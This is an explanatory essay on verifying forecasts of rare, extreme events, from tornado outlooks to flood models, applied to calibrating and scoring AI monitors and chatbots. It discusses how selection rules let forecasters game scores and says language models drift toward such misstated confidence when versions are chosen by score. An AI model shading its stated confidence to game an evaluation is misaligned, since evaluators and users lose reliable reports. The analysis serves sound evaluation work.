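The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall and the best on the extremes. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06. Most are that high partly because noise pushed them up, so the predictable part averages only a third of 2.06, or 0.69. On these cases, the perfect forecast is about 1.4 too low on average, because no forecaster can predict the noise, while the extremist's is about 1.1 too high.

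Stating a full probability distribution doesn't prevent the reversal. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's log score was 1.22 and the extremist's was 5.90 (lower is better), but on the top 5% of outcomes the extremist did better, with 1.88 against 2.30. The reversal disappears when most of the variance is predictable, because the perfect forecaster's predictions are then close even for extreme outcomes. The distortion is therefore worst for events that are hard to foresee, which are likely to include AI failures that surprise their developers.

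### Two ways to read the same record

Murphy and Winkler pointed out in 1987 that the joint distribution of forecast $F$ and outcome $Y$ can be split in two ways. With square brackets for "the distribution of",

$$[F,Y]=[F]\,[Y\mid F]\qquad\text{and}\qquad[F,Y]=[Y]\,[F\mid Y]$$

The first product combines how often the forecaster issues each forecast with what happens afterwards. Calibration is a property of $[Y\mid F]$. The second combines how often each outcome occurs with the forecasts that preceded it. Suppose a monitor rates 10,000 requests:

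| Stated chance of harm | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The monitor is perfectly calibrated when requests are grouped by forecast, as they are in the rows. But it gave the 290 requests in the "Harmful" column an average 14% chance of harm, so a reviewer who reads only that column may conclude that it badly underestimates danger. That conclusion would be a mistake, because every request in the column was harmful and any forecast below 100% would look too low.

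The columns show that the monitor can partly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It gave its higher rating to 69% of the harmful requests and 8% of the harmless ones. This ability is separate from calibration. A tool that gave every harmful request a 40% probability of harm and every harmless one 30% would separate them perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because the correct probabilities would be 100% and 0%.

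*Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables* (Bellier, Zin and Bontron, 2017) shows the same problem in the rank histogram, a standard check on weather forecasts. An ensemble forecast is a set of simulations of the same day, and the histogram shows where the observed value falls among them. The histogram should be flat if the forecasts are calibrated, but sorting the cases by what was observed makes it clearly uneven even for calibrated forecasts.

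### Giving disasters extra weight

A milder-looking approach keeps every case but counts the disasters more heavily. It fails for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of disaster is $q$ and announces $p$, and the evaluator multiplies the Brier score by $w_1$ when disaster strikes and by $w_0$ when it does not. The expected penalty is

$$q\,w_1(1-p)^2+(1-q)\,w_0\,p^2$$

and its minimum lies at

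$$p=\frac{q\,w_1}{q\,w_1+(1-q)\,w_0}$$

With equal weights this gives $p=q$, as a proper score should. If disasters count 100 times as much, a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% does best by announcing 50%. If only disasters count, so that $w_0=0$, the best announcement is always 100%. Lerch and colleagues give the general result, which Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011. When the weight $w(y)$ depends on the outcome, a forecaster who believes the density is $g$ minimizes the expected penalty by announcing a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$. Developers who give rare harmful examples extra weight in training distort a classifier's probabilities in the same way, unless they correct for it afterwards.

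Some weighted scores avoid the problem by weighting thresholds rather than outcomes, and in the simulation they rank the perfect forecaster first again. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, by Allen, Bhend and colleagues, extends the idea to calibration checks, which otherwise have the same problem.

### Selecting by the forecast

An evaluator can validly select cases by their stated probability. If events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, they still do after the evaluator discards every other forecast. So an evaluator can collect all the answers a model gave with at least 99% confidence and count the errors. If the error rate exceeds 1% by more than chance would explain, the model is overconfident on those answers.

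Selecting cases by their forecast probability is harder when the evaluator estimates that probability from a handful of samples. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020) note in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence* that sorting cases by the ensemble's own values, such as its average, produces uneven histograms even for a reliable system. The cases with the highest averages include many where the simulations came out high by chance, and that chance doesn't affect the observed value. Agreement between a language model's answers has the same weakness. If a model would give its most common answer 80% of the time in the long run, ten samples will still all agree about one time in nine. To measure the model's underlying agreement on "unanimous" questions, an evaluator should select the questions with one set of samples and measure agreement on a second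 set.

Selecting cases is also difficult when comparing two systems. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency with a cheap automated system, A, and a more expensive one, B, whose forecasters see A's forecast before they issue their own. The agency will shut B down unless it forecasts heavy rain (at least 20 mm in an hour) better than A does. Every way of choosing which hours to score gives someone a reason to misstate the forecast.

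| Hours the agency scores | How a team can exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B forecasts the amount it would expect if it knew that at least 20 mm would fall |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B raises a lower forecast to 20 mm whenever it expects 20 mm to beat A's forecast |
| Either forecast or the observed rain reached 20 mm | B does the same, and otherwise forecasts 19.9 mm |
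| A forecast at least 20 mm | B gains nothing, but A can stop at 19.9 mm and avoid every comparison |

Under the second rule, for example, if A forecasts 5 mm and B expects 15 mm, the hour goes unscored when B forecasts honestly. By forecasting 20 mm instead, B gets the hour counted and still beats A on average. Language models will drift towards the same behaviour, even if nobody intends it, when a company repeatedly picks the version with the best score. When evaluators compare AI systems, they can avoid all four rules by scoring every system on the same questions and choosing those questions without looking at any system's confidence.

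### Selecting by circumstances known beforehand

The last valid method sorts cases by information the forecaster had when making the forecast. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue show that a reliable ensemble must stay reliable within each stratum defined this way, for example by the latest observations or by a separate forecast issued at the same time. This is a stronger requirement than overall calibration. The health assistant that stated 95% confidence for every question was calibrated overall but not on emergencies, even though the questions made clear which cases were emergencies. Such a failure shows that the system did not use some of the information available to it.

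It would be unfair to select cases using information that became available only after the forecast. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts rain a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. It gives every day an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B, and it rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her two sunny days got a far gloomier forecast than B's equally sunny days. She is right, but nobody could have picked out those two days in advance.

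A selection can easily be invalid even if it doesn't use the outcome itself. If a hospital sorts a chatbot's answers by a blood test taken the next day, the chatbot may look overconfident about patients with bad results only because it couldn't have known those results. The hospital may still want to measure this overconfidence, because it shows which patients are at risk, but the measurement doesn't show that the chatbot misused the information it had.

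### How the Storm Prediction Center divides its record

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, issues outlooks for tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind that give the probability of at least one such event within 25 miles of any point. Kay and Brooks, in *Verification of Probabilistic Severe Storm Forecasts at the SPC*, describe how the centre designed these probabilities together with the method for checking them. They placed storm reports from 1980 to 1994 on a grid with 80 km spacing and smoothed them over time and space to get a base rate for every place and day of the year. This gave them a standard for judging the forecasts before the first experimental ones were issued in March 1999.

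Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, checked the outlooks issued from 2009 to 2016 against base rates computed the same way from 1982 to 2011. The two periods overlap from 2009 to 2011, so they aren't fully separate. The researchers calculated Brier skill scores, on which 0 means no better than the base rate, separately for ordinary severe weather and for a "significant" class of tornadoes rated EF2 or higher, hail at least 2 inches across, and gusts of at least 75 miles per hour.

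| Hazard, same-day outlook | All severe events | Significant events |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.093 | −0.001 |
| Hail | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Tornadoes | 0.049 | 0.028 |

The order of the hazards reverses for significant events. The centre forecasts wind best overall, but its outlooks for violent wind have no skill. Part of the drop comes from the format, since a forecaster can give significant events only a 10% probability or none at all, while the base rate varies smoothly from place to place. The overall wind score of 0.093 would still mislead a user who needs to prepare for violent wind.

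Dividing the record by lead time, region, season and wind shear was just as informative. For severe weather of any kind, skill fell from 0.055 one day ahead to 0.028 two days ahead. It was highest over the central and northern Great Plains and the Midwest, and often negative in the West, southern Texas and the Atlantic Southeast. Forecasts did worst in summer and early autumn. They also showed no skill on days with very little wind shear, the change of wind with height that helps storms organize. The division by wind shear, however, uses conditions reconstructed for the day itself, which the forecasters also had to predict.

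The definition of an event can also change partway through a record. In January 2010 the Weather Service raised the minimum size of "severe" hail from 0.75 to 1 inch, and the number of reports fell considerably. Herman and colleagues judged each forecast by the definition in force when the centre issued the forecast. AI evaluators need the same rule when a company changes its definition of a harmful request.

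### False skill from pooled base rates

Dividing the record and then combining it again into one number can make forecasts with no skill appear skillful, as Hamill and Juras (2006) show in *Measuring forecast skill*. They imagine a planet with two islands, where the best possible forecast is each island's usual climate. Daily temperatures vary around $+\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the event being forecast is a temperature above zero.

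With $\alpha=1$, the event occurs on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Forecasting these probabilities every day gives a Brier score of 0.1335 on both islands, the same as the local base rate's score, so the skill is zero. If an evaluator pools the islands, the base rate becomes 50% and its score is 0.25. The same forecasts now have an apparent skill of 1 − 0.1335/0.25, or about 0.47, which increases as the difference between the climates grows.

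AI evaluators often pool sources that differ far more than the islands do. Suppose half the requests in a test come from ordinary users, with 0.1% of them harmful, and half from testers trying to break the system, with 50% harmful. A filter that uses only the source assigns every ordinary user's request a 0.1% chance of being harmful and every tester's request a 50% chance. It can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones within either source, yet its pooled skill score is 0.33. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, it ranks the harmful one higher 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

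Pooling can also let one stratum dominate the combined score. In a variant of the island example, the forecasts are useless on the first island and good on the second. Hamill and Juras scored them with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled score was 0.193, close to the average of the two. When the event became common on the second island (26% of days against 2%), the pooled score rose to 0.499, almost the second island's own 0.53. For an AI system, the stratum where errors are rarest has the least influence on the pooled score, however serious those errors are.

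The effect is also large in real forecasts. For winter rain above 5 mm in a day across the United States, the pooled threat score was 0.415. When Hamill and Juras sorted locations into six climate groups and averaged the groups' scores, the result was about 0.28.

They recommend scoring each group separately and, if a single number is needed, averaging the groups' scores. Another option is to define the event relative to each place, such as rain above the local 95th percentile, which makes the base rates equal. That works poorly for AI safety, because a dose can be fatal whether or not it is unusual for that kind of question. Their simplest advice, which applies directly to AI, is to check before trusting a score that forecasts consisting only of the local base rates get zero.

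### Storms without an outlook

A forecaster can also affect the verification record by not issuing a forecast. Hitchens and Brooks (2017), in *Determining Criteria for Missed Events to Evaluate Significant Severe Convective Outlooks*, examined the Storm Prediction Center's outlooks for significant events from 2005 to 2015. For successive updates of the outlook, they calculated the hit rate, here the share of grid squares with a storm report that lay inside an outlook area. They did this once using only days with an outlook and once adding days that should have had one.

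| Hazard | Only days with an outlook | Missed-event days added |
|---|---|---|
| Significant tornadoes | 0.74–0.79 | 0.49–0.65 |
| Significant wind | 0.48–0.51 | 0.09–0.17 |

Forecasters predicted about half of the violent wind on the days when they issued outlooks warning of it, but at most a sixth over all the days that warranted one. They issued about 10 of these outlooks a year, while 51 were warranted under the researchers' criteria.

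Hitchens and Brooks had to devise those criteria because the centre has no rule for when an outlook is due. They smoothed each day's storm reports into the map a forecaster might have drawn knowing where the storms would strike. They counted a missed event if the area with at least a 10% probability covered ten or more grid squares. They admit the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

Adding days because storms struck is selection by outcome, but it is valid for the hit rate. The hit rate is the share of events that were forecast, so calculating it requires all the events and no quiet days. Calibration requires the quiet days too, so Herman and colleagues kept every day and treated the area outside an outlook as a forecast of zero.

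Reviewing only the conversations that an AI monitor flags creates the same gap. The reviewers can learn how many flags were false alarms, but to learn about the harmful conversations the monitor missed, they would also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If an assistant hands difficult questions to a human, the evaluator should likewise report those questions separately. Dropping them may make a more cautious system look better or worse than it is.

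### Choosing strata for an AI system

For AI, a sound evaluation defines the strata before anyone grades an answer, based on the subject of the input and how much harm an error could do. An evaluator of a health chatbot might write a rule that classes a question as an emergency if it mentions chest pain, poisoning, heavy bleeding or another listed sign. People who can't see the chatbot's answers then apply the rule to the questions. The harm from an error depends on where the answer is used, so a drug-dose question in a quiz and the same question from a hospital system belong in different strata.

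Cases have to be sorted by the harm an error could do, estimated in advance. Sorting them by the harm that actually followed would be selecting by outcome. A wrong dose that a nurse noticed in time, a wrong dose that reached the patient, and all the correct doses belong in the same stratum.

Fixing the strata early also protects against chance findings. If a perfectly calibrated model states 95% confidence on 10,000 questions, and an evaluator divides them into 100 topics of 100 questions each, each topic should have about five errors. But the chance that at least one topic has 11 or more is about two in three. An evaluator who searches the results for the worst topic and reports it as a weakness may therefore be reporting noise. The search is still worth doing if the evaluator tests that topic again on new questions.

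Selecting by the input also lets an evaluator collect or write thousands of emergency questions without waiting for users to ask them, even though emergencies may be only one question in 200. This doesn't bias a calibration check within the stratum, as long as the questions resemble real emergencies and nobody chose them because models get them wrong.

### Reviews that start from incidents

Many investigations of AI systems start from a list of failures, which recreates the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose reviewers gather 20 cases in which a patient was harmed after following an assistant's advice, and find that the assistant stated 95% confidence in all 20. If it stated 95% confidence on 400 similar questions, including these 20, and the other 380 answers were right, it was perfectly calibrated, even though the list alone makes it look overconfident. A rival that expressed grave doubt about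 every answer would score well on the same 20 cases but be useless in practice.

Reviewers can still use a list of incidents that went wrong to build a fair test. They can describe each incident using only information the system had at the time, such as "a parent asks about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product". They can then find every case in the logs that fits the description, including those that ended well, and compare confidence with accuracy. They should leave the original incidents out of the count or repeat the test on new cases, because they chose the description on the basis that those incidents went wrong.

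When there are too many harmless cases to examine, reviewers can keep every harmful case and a known random fraction of the harmless ones, then weight the harmless ones to correct for the selection. Suppose a monitor assigns a 1% chance of harm to each of 10,000 requests, and 100 are harmful. Keeping all 100 and one in every hundred of the others leaves 199 requests, about half of them harmful. Counting each of the 99 harmless requests 100 times restores the true rate of 1%. This correction is impossible if nobody recorded the fraction, and most incident lists don't record the harmless cases.

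### Calibration on many groups at once

Dividing questions by topic, language, user and consequence produces overlapping groups, and recalibrating one can make another less well calibrated. Multicalibration deals with them together. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it to protect groups of people from unfair predictions. An auditor who looks at the results may find a group for which the predictions were too low, either because of a flaw in the algorithm or because the group was lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibrated predictions for every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data available beforehand, and for no others.

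Let $\mathcal C$ be the chosen collection of groups and $p^*$ the true probability of the event given the available information. A predictor is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal C$ and every stated value $v$,

$$\bigl|\,v-\mathbb E[\,p^*\mid \text{case in }S,\ \text{stated value }v\,]\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

apart from a small allowed fraction of each group. So if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and emergencies are in the collection, emergency answers stated at 95% must be right at least 90% of the time.

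To achieve this, the algorithm searches for a group and a stated value where the average is off by more than $\alpha$, shifts the predictions for those cases, and searches again. Correcting a gap $g$ for a share $s$ of all cases lowers the mean squared error by $sg^2$. Since that error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and the final predictions are at least as accurate as the original ones. For the health assistant's emergencies, the improvement is the same 0.0006 as before, which is too small to notice in an average score, but the algorithm still makes the correction because it measures the gap directly.

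The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, and including two groups doesn't include their overlap. Suppose an assistant states 90% for every question, and a quarter of the questions fall in each cell of this table:

| Accuracy | About a child | About an adult |
|---|---|---|
| In Swahili | 80% | 100% |
| In English | 100% | 80% |

Accuracy is 90% for children, adults, Swahili and English, so the assistant is perfectly multicalibrated on those four groups. But it is 10 points overconfident about children in Swahili. To detect this, the evaluator has to add combinations of the groups to the collection being checked.

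A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction for each group match the average outcome. As *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) explains, it does not separate predictions by their stated values. Suppose a model is right in 60% of emergencies but states 90% confidence in half of them and 30% in the other half, regardless of which answers are right. It passes because its average confidence is also 60%. Multiaccuracy is therefore too weak for judging dangerous confidence, since the harm comes from the answers stated at 90%.

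### The demand for data

Each group needs enough cases at each stated confidence level. Measuring an accuracy of about 60% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 cases, so ten confidence levels take about 3,700. If one question in 200 is an emergency and the evaluator relies on ordinary traffic, they would have to grade about 740,000 questions to get that many emergencies. If they collect emergencies directly, they only have to grade about 3,700.

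Adding more groups requires relatively little extra data, because in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bounds the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups and strict tolerances increase it most. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{k+2}$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of levels in the quantity predicted. For a plain probability, which has one level, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a single average. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) also proves a lower bound that applies to very small collections of groups, so using fewer groups doesn't remove the need for more data when tolerances are strict.

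Some definitions of multicalibration also allow dilution. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) measures multicalibration error by adding up $\hat y_t-y_t$, prediction minus outcome, over a group's cases at each stated value, without dividing by the size of the group. For the health assistant, the sum over 500 emergencies is 475 − 300 = 175. A tolerance of 1% of all 100,000 questions is 1,000, so the assistant would pass. Dividing 175 by the 500 emergencies gives the 35-point gap. To interpret a claim that a system is multicalibrated, a reader needs to know which definition its developers used and how small a group it covers.

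### Dangerous groups that nobody listed

The most serious objection is that the collection of groups may omit the dangerous one. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) raises this objection directly against multicalibration and proposes looking for overlooked groups in how the prediction model arranges its cases. The learned map of miscalibration has a similar purpose. Both methods can find groups that nobody would have named, but only if the data contain enough evidence of them.

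Multicalibration can cover many groups without anyone naming them one by one. For example, a collection could contain every combination of four recorded attributes. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, such as "mentions a child" or "mentions a medicine", that makes about 3.7 million groups. The amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so this collection requires only about three times as much data as 100 groups of the same size. But finding the groups that need correction can take too much computation when the collection is very rich, and the theory gives no guarantee for groups below a minimum size.

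The reply also holds only if some recorded attribute marks the danger. Suppose a chatbot is overconfident with people who hide a suicidal intention behind a question about a medicine. If the attributes record only the medicine, no combination of the 50 will separate these people from everyone else who asks about it. The evaluation can find the problem only after someone who knows how such questions are phrased adds the missing attribute or writes the test cases.

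## Scoring yes-or-no warnings of rare events

Weather services and AI systems often have to turn their confidence into a yes-or-no decision. A weather service issues a warning or doesn't, a chatbot answers or refuses, and a monitor lets a request through or escalates it to a person. Once someone has chosen the probability at which to act, an evaluator can score these decisions directly. The simplest score, the share of decisions that were right, works badly when the event is rare.

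### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits ($a$) | 72 false alarms ($b$) |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 misses ($c$) | 2,680 correct negatives ($d$) |

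Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. But a letter to *Science* that August pointed out that an ignoramus could do about as well by never forecasting a tornado. On Finley's own record, this strategy would have been right 98.2% of the time. Ebert and Milne, who retell the story, note that this problem is now called the accuracy paradox. It applies equally to AI. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

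Finley did have skill, as G. K. Gilbert showed within weeks. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of the occasions, so 100 warnings issued at random would have caught about 1.8 tornadoes. Finley's 100 warnings caught 28, about 15 times as many.

### Five scores for one table

The critical success index, which Gilbert proposed in 1884, leaves out the correct negatives, so nobody gets credit for quiet days:

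$$\text{CSI}=\frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

Finley's forecasts score 28/123, or 0.23. This measure doesn't subtract hits that come from luck, so a forecaster who always warns still scores slightly above zero.

The Heidke and Peirce scores do subtract luck, and they start from the same number. Random forecasts with 100 warnings would have been right 2,655.6 times on average, so Finley beat chance by 52.4. The Heidke score divides this by the most that anyone could gain over those random forecasts, 2,803 − 2,655.6 = 147.4, which gives 0.36. The Peirce score divides it by what perfect forecasts would gain over random forecasts of their own kind. Perfect forecasts would have contained 51 warnings instead of 100, and would have beaten random forecasts with 51 warnings by 100.1. So Finley's Peirce score is 52.4/100.1, or 0.52. In terms of the table,

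$$\text{Heidke}=\frac{2(ad-bc)}{(a+b)(b+d)+(a+c)(c+d)},\qquad \text{Peirce}=\frac{a}{a+c}-\frac{b}{b+d}=H-F$$

where $H$ is the hit rate (54.9% for Finley) and $F$ is the false alarm rate (2.6%).

Meteorologists designed two more recent scores for rare events. With $p$ for the base rate, they are the extreme dependency score (EDS) and the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI):

$$\text{EDS}=\frac{2\ln p}{\ln(Hp)}-1$$

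$$\text{SEDI}=\frac{\ln F-\ln H-\ln(1-F)+\ln(1-H)}{\ln F+\ln H+\ln(1-F)+\ln(1-H)}$$

All five have a maximum of 1.

| | Finley | Never warn | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Critical success index | 0.23 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| EDS | 0.74 | undefined | 1 |
| SEDI | 0.75 | undefined | undefined |

Finley's forecasts look poor, middling or good depending on the score used. The table also shows a serious flaw in the EDS, which reaches its maximum when a forecaster warns of a tornado every time.

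### Why good forecasts can score near zero

The newer scores were a response to a problem with the older ones. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, studied what happens when an evaluator raises the bar for what counts as an event, for example from 5 mm of rain to 20 mm. They assumed that the number of warnings stays in proportion to the number of events and that the hit rate falls as a power of the base rate:

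$$H\approx\kappa\,p^{\delta}$$

Random forecasts that issue as many warnings as there are events have a hit rate equal to $p$, so their $\delta$ is 1. Better forecasts have a smaller $\delta$. In an analysis of 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, $\delta$ was about 0.21 for the UK Met Office's model and 0.48 for forecasts that repeated the previous six hours' rain.

The next table shows the scores of a forecaster with $\delta=0.21$, $\kappa=1$ and one warning per event as the event gets rarer. With one warning per event, the Heidke and Peirce scores are identical.

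| Base rate | Hit rate | Critical success index | Peirce and Heidke | EDS | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.01% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The older scores approach zero as events become rarer because the hit rate does. When events are rare, the Peirce score is almost equal to the hit rate, and the critical success index is about half of it. Yet the forecaster's advantage over chance grows. At a base rate of 10%, the hit rate is 6 times that of random warnings, and at 0.01% it is about 1,400 times. Another common measure, the odds ratio $ad/bc$, rises instead, from 36 to nearly 2,000 over the same range. Meteorologists who compared scores for heavy rain in 2004 found this contradiction in real forecasts.

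The EDS stays constant as events become rarer because it measures how fast the hit rate falls. Substituting $H=p^{\delta}$ into its formula gives $2/(1+\delta)-1$, which is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for a hit rate that never falls.

The falling scores reflect real errors. The forecaster in the bottom row misses 86% of the events, and someone whose house is in the storm's path cares more about that than about a rate of decay. The older scores mislead only when people take a low value to mean that the forecasts are hardly better than guessing.

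### Repairing the extreme dependency score

Stephenson and colleagues admitted that the EDS ignores false alarms, and advised publishing it with the frequency bias, which is the number of warnings divided by the number of events. In *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011), Ferro and Stephenson calculated the expected EDS, with and without a warning, for a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is $q$. Warning gives the higher expected score whenever $q$ is above zero, so a forecaster who wants a good EDS should always warn.

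The EDS also depends on the base rate, even if the forecasting system hasn't changed. Ferro and Stephenson illustrate this with artificial records of 1,000 forecasts:

| Record | Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | EDS | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| More events, same system | 30% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| More events, one warning per event | 30% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

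The extremal dependence index replaces $p$ with $F$ in the EDS formula, giving $(\ln F-\ln H)/(\ln F+\ln H)$. When events are very rare and there are as many warnings as events, the false alarm rate is close to the base rate, so the replacement keeps the behaviour that made the EDS attractive. It also brings false alarms into the formula and removes the base rate. Adding the terms in $1-F$ and $1-H$ gives SEDI, which stays the same when the labels "event" and "non-event" are swapped.

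Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating SEDI only after adjusting the warning threshold so that there are as many warnings as events. Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014) made this adjustment in *Verification of extreme weather events*, which assessed the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' forecasts of extreme temperature, wind and rain. They warned that the resulting SEDI shows potential skill rather than actual skill. It describes how well the forecasts could separate events from non-events after the adjustment, and users who receive the unadjusted forecasts may do worse. Finley's 0.75 doesn't meet the condition, because he issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes and a plain yes or no has no threshold to adjust.

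The adjustment also makes the score depend somewhat on the base rate again. In the last row of the table, the system has to warn more readily because there are more events, and its SEDI drops from 0.71 to 0.66.

### The case for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne set three requirements and argue that the Peirce score is the only score in the literature adequate for rare and severe events.

A score must correct for chance, which rules out accuracy.

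A score must also have the right direction of fit, a term borrowed from philosophy. Forecasts should fit the weather, so the evaluator should take the events as given and measure how well the forecasts matched them. A forecaster can't excuse a low score by saying there were too few tornadoes. The Heidke score fails because it compares Finley with a perfect forecaster, who would have issued 51 warnings, but sets the level of chance by Finley's 100. Scores that include the share of warnings that came true also fail, because they judge the weather against the forecasts.

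Finally, a score must count a miss as worse than a false alarm. Ebert and Milne compare two records that each contain 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. Record A has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and record B has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both are 98.8% accurate and have a Heidke score of 0.62, but the Peirce score is 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B.

Their list of scores includes neither the EDS nor SEDI, so their claim that only the Peirce score qualifies needs testing against them. The EDS is out, because it rewards constant warnings. SEDI does much better. It gives random forecasts zero, at least in large samples. It uses only the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and both take the events as given. It also prefers A to B, by 0.94 to 0.82, and this is no accident. SEDI can be written as

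$$\text{SEDI}=\frac{\ln(ad)-\ln(bc)}{2\ln\!\big[(a+c)(b+d)\big]-\ln(abcd)}$$

Swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms changes only one quantity in the SEDI formula, $(a+c)(b+d)$, which is the number of events times the number of non-events. As long as correct negatives outnumber hits, this product is smaller for the record with fewer misses, which gives a skilful forecaster a higher SEDI. SEDI therefore passes all three tests, so the Peirce score is not the only score that meets the requirements.

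An older argument for the Peirce score has a similar gap. In 1992 Gandin and Murphy called a score equitable if it gives every random or constant forecaster the same expected score and is a weighted sum of the four cells, with weights that depend only on the base rate. Only the Peirce score and simple rescalings of it meet both conditions. In *Equitability Revisited*, Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) defend the first condition, because without it a guesser can outrank a skilled forecaster. They find no similar justification for the second, which excludes every score that stays informative as events get rarer. However, scores that don't meet the second condition can be biased in small samples. With a base rate of 2% and 1,000 forecasts, a forerunner of SEDI gives random forecasts about −0.5 on average, and the bias shrinks to 0.01 only in samples of more than 25,000.

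The requirement about errors also deserves a closer look, because the Peirce score doesn't know how much harm a miss does. Each miss costs $1/(a+c)$ and each false alarm costs $1/(b+d)$. For Finley, one miss therefore counts as much as 2,752/51, or 54, false alarms. The figure would be the same if his tornadoes had only knocked over fences. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is $q$ gains from a warning if

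$$\frac{q}{p}>\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which means whenever $q$ exceeds the base rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the best way to raise a monitor's Peirce score is to flag everything with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. That may be right for nerve gas, but it is absurd for rude jokes. Ebert and Milne concede that their score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, and treat the question of how many is too many as a separate one. It depends on the cost of each kind of error.

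The choice of score affects which warning threshold forecasters choose. Ebert and Milne revisit a 2004 study of avalanche forecasts that issued a warning if at least $k$ of the most similar past days had avalanches. The Peirce score favours $k=2$ for the Swiss data and $k=3$ for the Scottish data, while the Heidke score favours $k=3$ for the Swiss data and $k=5$ for the Scottish data. At least 70% of the Swiss warnings were false alarms, whatever the value of $k$.

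### How the warning threshold changes both scores

A theoretical result in *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that the Peirce score falls to zero. Baggio and Muzy use the same kind of model as Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with a predictable part and noise, and find that the Peirce score of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities rises towards 1 as the event gets rarer.

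The two results differ in how readily the forecaster warns. Stephenson and colleagues keep the number of warnings in proportion to the number of events. Baggio and Muzy's forecaster warns whenever the probability exceeds the base rate, which produces more and more warnings per event. The difference is dramatic in their model when half the variance is predictable and the base rate is 0.1%:

| | One warning per event | Warn above a 0.1% chance |
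|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 17% | 93% |
| False alarm rate | 0.08% | 9.9% |
| Share of warnings that come true | 17% | 0.9% |
| Peirce | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| SEDI | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The forecaster's knowledge is the same in both columns. Warning on a tenth of all occasions raises the Peirce score from very poor to excellent, and SEDI rises almost as much. SEDI is harder to game than the EDS, but it still rewards a forecaster for warning freely unless the forecasts are adjusted to give one warning per event. Anyone who publishes either score should also publish the number of warnings.

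### What researchers chose in 2026

Recent studies have not settled on one score. Baggio and Muzy compare two ways of training a neural network to forecast strong wind and heavy rain in southeastern France, and want to see how the comparison changes as the events get rarer. They use the Peirce score as their main yes-or-no measure, citing Ebert and Milne in support. They put the Heidke score and the critical success index in an appendix because both depend on how common the event is.

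Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), in *Hapi*, use two scores to evaluate Hapi, an AI model that forecasts river flow across the contiguous United States. To compare models on floods of a given rarity, they use F1, or $2a/(2a+b+c)$, which always ranks models in the same order as the critical success index. They chose F1 because it balances misses against false alarms without requiring anyone to state how much harm each does. To compare floods of different rarity, they use SEDI. At three days ahead, Hapi's F1 falls from 0.80 for floods expected every year or two to 0.21 for 100-year floods, while its SEDI falls from 0.93 to 0.72. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Hapi is less skilful at forecasting rarer floods. The drop in its hit rate from 78% to 21% supports this conclusion.

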